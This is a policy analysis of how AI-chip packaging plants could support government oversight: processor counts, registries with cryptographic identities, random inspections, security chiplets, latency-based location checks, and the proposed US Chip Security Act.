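Company records can change an outside estimate a great deal. Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 processors from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed the actual number. Public statements can also be misread, because "GPU" can mean either a die or a package. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, but he was counting dies, and each package holds two, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million packages. SemiAnalysis found the same problem in NVL144, Nvidia's planned name for its Rubin rack, which counts the 144 dies in the rack's 72 packages.

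The most useful records are confidential. TSMC knows how many wafers it packages for each customer, how many packages fit on each wafer and how many fail. A customer's competitors could use these figures to work out its plans and costs. The headline of *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) describes TSMC's whole supply chain for panel packaging as under a gag order, which suggests that the company is just as protective of its own technology. Foundries already send BIS quarterly figures for some customers, all of them authorised designers.

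A verifier would need access to the packaging plant's records and a way to compare them with other companies' records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes monitoring the production of HBM and logic dies, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. Suppose a plant reports 1 million working B200s and a 98 per cent yield. It must have started about 1.02 million packages, using about 8.16 million memory stacks at eight per package. If the memory makers delivered 8.5 million stacks, the plant should have about 340,000 left. If it doesn't, someone may have the memory for another 42,000 processors.

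The weak point in this check is that the plant could overstate its failures. If its real yield was 99 per cent and it reported 98, it could hide about 10,000 working processors among the rejects, and its memory records would still balance. A verifier would therefore have to examine the failed packages or see them destroyed.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a census based on chipmakers' records could find the vast majority of processors already in use, because a few large companies own most of them. They doubt that the census could ever be complete, since a government might press companies under its jurisdiction to falsify their records. Packaging records also don't show where each processor went after it left the factory, so a verifier would need sales and shipping documents to find out. Epoch AI's estimates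 of who owns the world's AI chips do not explicitly model chips smuggled into China.

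## What oversight could be carried out at the packaging step?

Every processor passes through a packaging plant before it is sold, so the plant could do more for a government than provide totals. It could report what went into each package, give each processor an identity and enter it in a registry, admit inspectors, or build a security component into the package.

Few proposals name packaging companies. BIS gave them duties in its foundry rule of January 2025, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of packaging as well as chip production. Most other proposals cover AI chips in general, and governments could apply them at the packaging step or elsewhere.

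*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 general mechanisms into four categories of feasibility. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working prototypes or products. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The ratings are one author's judgement, based on published work rather than tests. The table gives the rating of the mechanism closest to each task.

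| Task for the packaging company | Does a proposal name packaging? | Rating of the closest mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Report what it assembled | Yes | Near-term |
| Identify and register each processor | No, a general chip measure | Near-term |
| Admit inspectors | Yes, in the draft treaty | Currently deployable |
| Build in a security component | No, a general chip measure | Requires R&D |

### Reporting what went into the package

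Approved packaging companies already attest to transistor counts for some designers. They could also report the dies in each product, the foundry that made them, the number of memory stacks, and how many packages the plant started and how many passed the final test. Plants record most of this anyway to find the causes of bad yields, so reporting it would take little extra work.

Such reports would show a government what happened to the dies. A foundry knows how many dies it made, and a memory maker knows how many stacks it sold, but only the packaging company knows that two dies and eight stacks became one processor. If Sophgo had told TSMC that an approved plant would package its dies, and no approved plant had then reported receiving them, BIS would have had a reason to ask where 2 to 3 million dies had gone.

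These records are commercially sensitive, but a national regulator can keep the figures secret and accept them after a delay of a few months, as BIS does with the quarterly reports from foundries. An international body would find it harder to reassure companies, because its staff would come from countries with competing chipmakers.

### Giving each processor an identity

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies give every advanced AI chip a unique identity and track it from the factory to its destruction. Belfield suggests that a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of these is an outsourced assembly and test (OSAT) company, so the registry would miss some processors as more packaging moves to companies such as Amkor.

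*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also proposes a global registry, as part of a plan to let governments halt training runs above a set size. This plan would need a more complete registry than export control does, because a few large unregistered clusters could defeat it.

The simplest identity is a number printed on the package, but anyone can copy it. A cryptographic key is safer. The processor stores a secret key that never leaves it, and the registry holds a matching public key. To check a processor, the registry sends it a random number, the processor signs it with the secret key, and the registry verifies the signature with the public key. Ansari points out that the H100 already has keys fused into it during manufacture. Another method uses tiny random differences in the silicon as a fingerprint, but it needs more research.

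The packaging plant is a good place to register a processor because the package is the first object that corresponds to one. A foundry could register dies, but many of them never become part of a working processor, and it may not know which two will end up in the same B200. The packaging company switches on each finished processor for its final test and could read the public key then. A registry entry might develop like this:

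| Event | Who reports it | What the registry records |
|---|---|---|
| Final test | Packaging company | Public key, dies and memory stacks |
| First sale | Designer | Buyer and destination |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Address and date |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | New owner |
| Scrapping | Last owner | Evidence of destruction |

Resale is the hardest event to track, because a smuggler won't report it. Belfield would therefore hold the last registered owner responsible for a missing chip, which gives every company a reason to check its customers. A seller would stay responsible until the buyer confirmed the transfer.

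*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that American authorities broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 processors. With a registry, investigators who recovered one of the processors could have looked up its last registered owner, though the registry would not have stopped the shipments.

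The registry would miss processors sold before it opened, and Gomes lists older hardware among the unsolved problems of any such system. Belfield replies that AI chips go out of date so fast that stockpiling them doesn't work for long. This is only partly convincing, since the United States still restricts the H200, which uses a die from 2022. Growth in production is a better answer. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's 2026 output alone has more computing power than all existing AI chips combined, so a registry of new processors would cover more than half of the world's AI computing power after about a year.

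A registry also gives governments a list of who owns a valuable resource, and Ansari cites a warning that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse it. Limiting the registry to data-centre processors would protect most people and small companies, though large owners would still have to trust the government with the list. Belfield cites an estimate that advanced AI chips are less than 1 per cent of all chips made on processes finer than 7 nm.

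### What inspectors could learn

Belfield builds inspection into a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Members would export large numbers of advanced AI chips only to countries that follow the safety rules of a new International AI Agency. They would introduce the agreement in four stages:

1. They give chips unique identities and set up the registry.
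2. They make each holder responsible for its chips, and auditors make random checks at sites from chip factories to data centres.
3. They require security features in new chips.
4. They withhold chips from countries that don't follow the agency's rules.

The agreement's power comes from the production sites, because its members would make nearly all advanced chips and could refuse to ship any without an identity. Packaging plants would be the natural last checkpoint, although Belfield does not give them a separate role. An inspector there could compare the plant's records with the registry, examine rejected packages and sample good ones.

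| Method | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the key | Whether the processor is registered | Whether the plant made others in secret |
| X-ray or ultrasound | Number and rough size of the dies and stacks | Performance |
| Electrical test | TPP and memory bandwidth | Whether a buyer can restore disabled cores |
| Opening a sample | Who made the dies, and on which process | Who will use the other processors |

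The last method destroys the processor, but TechInsights used it to find TSMC's die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. The electrical test is similar to the one American laboratories already do on chips bound for China.

Inspectors don't have to check every processor. If a share m of the registered processors is missing and inspectors look for n of them at random, the chance that they discover at least one missing is

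P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Suppose a company has registered 100,000 processors and has secretly sold 1,000, or 1 per cent. If inspectors check 300 at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the company has sold only 100, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. This supports Belfield's argument that random audits are probably enough to catch diversion on the scale needed for a large training run. But the method works only for registered processors. If a plant secretly makes extra ones, they won't be in the registry, so inspectors there would also have to check its supplies of dies and memory.

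Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. The rating relies partly on evidence about data centres, and Ansari cites a study that found inspections of chip factories need some more research. Inspections of packaging plants may need it too, since inspectors would have to learn what scrap rates and material losses are normal.

Fear of losing trade secrets has blocked inspections before. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s it led American drug companies to lobby against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons. Belfield suggests that data-centre inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks. TSMC could similarly hand over sampled packages in a separate room and keep inspectors away from its production lines. That would protect its methods but make a hidden line harder to find.

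Some countries would see the agreement as unfair, because a few producers would decide who may buy the chips. Belfield accepts this criticism but argues that the agreement would at least give countries such as China a way to regain access, which the export controls of 2024 did not. That advantage is smaller now that BIS considers H200 sales to China case by case.

Producers outside the agreement are a more serious problem. Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China, so inspectors would have no right to enter SJ Semiconductor's plants. In 2024 Belfield cited assessments that Chinese self-sufficiency was years or even decades away. Huawei now makes AI processors in volume, though their combined computing power is a small fraction of Nvidia's. The agreement could therefore cover most of the world's new computing power but miss the Chinese chips that worry its members most.

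### Building security into the package

The best-known design for a built-in security component is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). Ansari describes it as a second, "guarantee" processor that sits beside the AI processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It monitors instructions and all data going in and out, and can count operations and produce signed records of what the AI processor did. Some versions would also stop the AI processor if a licence expired. If sensors detect that someone is opening the enclosure, the guarantee processor erases its secret keys and may also permanently disable the AI processor.

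With advanced packaging, the guarantee processor could be a chiplet made on an older, cheaper node and mounted on the same interposer as the AI dies. Several designers could use the same chiplet, so outside experts could examine one design instead of many. Ansari reports that the FlexHEG designers recommend open-source security circuits for this reason. The AI dies would still need to be changed so that they do not work if the chiplet is missing.

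Two other designs in Ansari have less to do with packaging. One spreads thousands of small locks across the AI die, and the foundry would have to make them as part of the die. Each lock takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The other design reuses the H100's existing performance counters. It is the cheapest but the weakest, because engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat.

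A tamper-evident package is simpler than a guarantee processor. The packaging company could add a coating or seal with a random pattern and record the pattern in the registry. An inspector could later compare the package with the record, and a difference would suggest that someone had opened the package. The coating or seal must not block cooling, and it can reveal tampering only if someone inspects it.

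How strong the protection has to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker:

- **Companies avoiding costs or reports.** They would mostly attack the software, and security methods that already exist could stop them in principle.
- **Well-funded groups in permissive countries.** They could also attack the hardware, but only selectively.
- **Governments with specialist laboratories.** They could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so for thousands would cost too much.

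For governments, Ansari therefore recommends the standard used in nuclear inspections, that an attack should leave evidence. This standard seems realistic for packages because a cluster big enough to matter would contain thousands of them, and inspectors would need to find only a few that someone had opened.

The component also creates risks. Ansari considers a hidden weakness inserted during design, packaging or wafer manufacture the most serious threat from governments, because it would spread to a whole production run. If a packaging plant installs a component that can switch processors off, whoever corrupts the plant may gain that power over every data centre it supplies. Opening random samples and publishing the design would reduce this risk but not remove it.

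Adding a chiplet would reduce yield only slightly at an experienced plant. At TSMC's success rate of about 99.8 per cent per attachment, it would ruin about one package in 500, or about 12,000 of the processors that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. At 99 per cent, it would ruin about 59,000. The effect on speed is less certain, because the chiplet would have to check all the data that processors exchange without slowing the exchange. Ansari calls this an open engineering question.

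Political resistance may be harder to overcome than the technical problems. Ansari rates remote disablement as technically in need of R&D and politically speculative, because few countries would accept data centres that Washington could turn off. The FlexHEG designers suggest requiring approval from a majority of a group of governments, though nobody has worked out the details. A component that can only prove a processor's identity would be much easier to accept than one that can shut it down.

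Time is also short. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that reaching wide use would take four more years. If work began now, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough for a few governments to impose such measures until some point between 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, but they support Ansari's advice to fund the research now and not to pass laws that assume the technology already works.

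### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Governments could check a processor's location much sooner. A trusted "landmark" server makes the same key check as a registry and measures how long the processor takes to answer. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a processor answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometres. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late, but the difference would be tens of milliseconds, which is far easier to measure. A slow answer is only weak evidence that a chip has been moved, though, because the network may just be busy.

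Ansari rates the software version of this method as near-term and the version with tamper-resistant hardware as requiring R&D. A study Ansari cites estimates that several dozen landmark servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The packaging company could play a small but useful part by registering each processor's key at the final test, so that the server can identify which processor should be answering.

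The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, could require such checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval on 26 March. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

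Supporters then tried to add the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year. In July, China's government denounced a plan to include three export-control measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed a group of chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to add three bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since it was among the three under consideration in November, but it is not yet law and its wording may change.

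The version that Representative Bill Huizenga filed for the defence bill in June is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. The department can choose among four kinds, and can set different ones for different regions and companies:

- regular audits or stock counts where the chips are installed
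- statements from a trusted company, usually American, that it still has all its chips and controls them securely
- location checks through a landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted

The bill also lets the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture or sale. That wording seems broad enough to include packaging companies, so the bill could provide a legal basis for a registry that starts at the final test.

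Packaging companies would have few other duties under the bill. Its security requirements don't apply to companies that fabricate chips without designing them. The bill doesn't define "fabricates", but a contract packager would have a good case for the same exemption. The bill also doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, or location checks that need hardware changes, so the first round of rules is unlikely to require a security chiplet. The department must study stronger mechanisms within two years and could then take up to two more years to require them. If the bill becomes law this month, those requirements could come as late as the end of 2030.

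The chip industry has publicly questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed this. Foster's account is believable for software checks, since the H100 already has the keys those checks need.

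Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so owners could prepare for them. This is a fair point, though the Commerce Department could make the visits unannounced. The June version also weakened the main requirement. The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while Huizenga limits it to what the department recommends. The department can also waive the requirements if they overburden American companies facing foreign competition.

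The bill would do little about chips already abroad, because its requirements apply when a chip is exported or changes hands. Nvidia could in principle offer location checks for older processors through a software update, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

### Choosing the place for each task

Each stage of a processor's life gives a government different information.

| Task | Foundry | Packaging plant | Border | Data centre |
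|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count processors | Counts dies, and many fail | Best | Sees only declared shipments | Small sites are hard to find |
| Give each an identity | Can put a key in the die | Best place to register it | Too late | Useful for older chips |
| Measure performance | Can't test the finished chip | Best, at the final test | Needs a laboratory | Needs the owner's help |
| Identify the user | Knows its own customer | Knows its own customer | Depends on documents | Best |
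| Confirm the location | No | No | Only while the chip passes through | Best |
| Limit what the chip does | Locks in the die | Added chiplet | No | Rules for the operator |

Registration at the final test is the most promising new task for packaging companies. It uses equipment they already have, needs no new component and reveals little about their methods. It would also make checks elsewhere more useful, because a customs officer could compare a shipment with the registry and a landmark server could detect which processors had stopped responding.

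Governments could begin with the plants that already work under American rules, which package most of the world's AI processors. BIS could make registration a condition of staying on its approved OSAT list. It would have to apply the same condition to TSMC's own packaging plants, or designers would have a reason to avoid the OSATs. For processors packaged in China, which the system would not cover, governments would still depend on intelligence, teardowns and estimates of memory supply.
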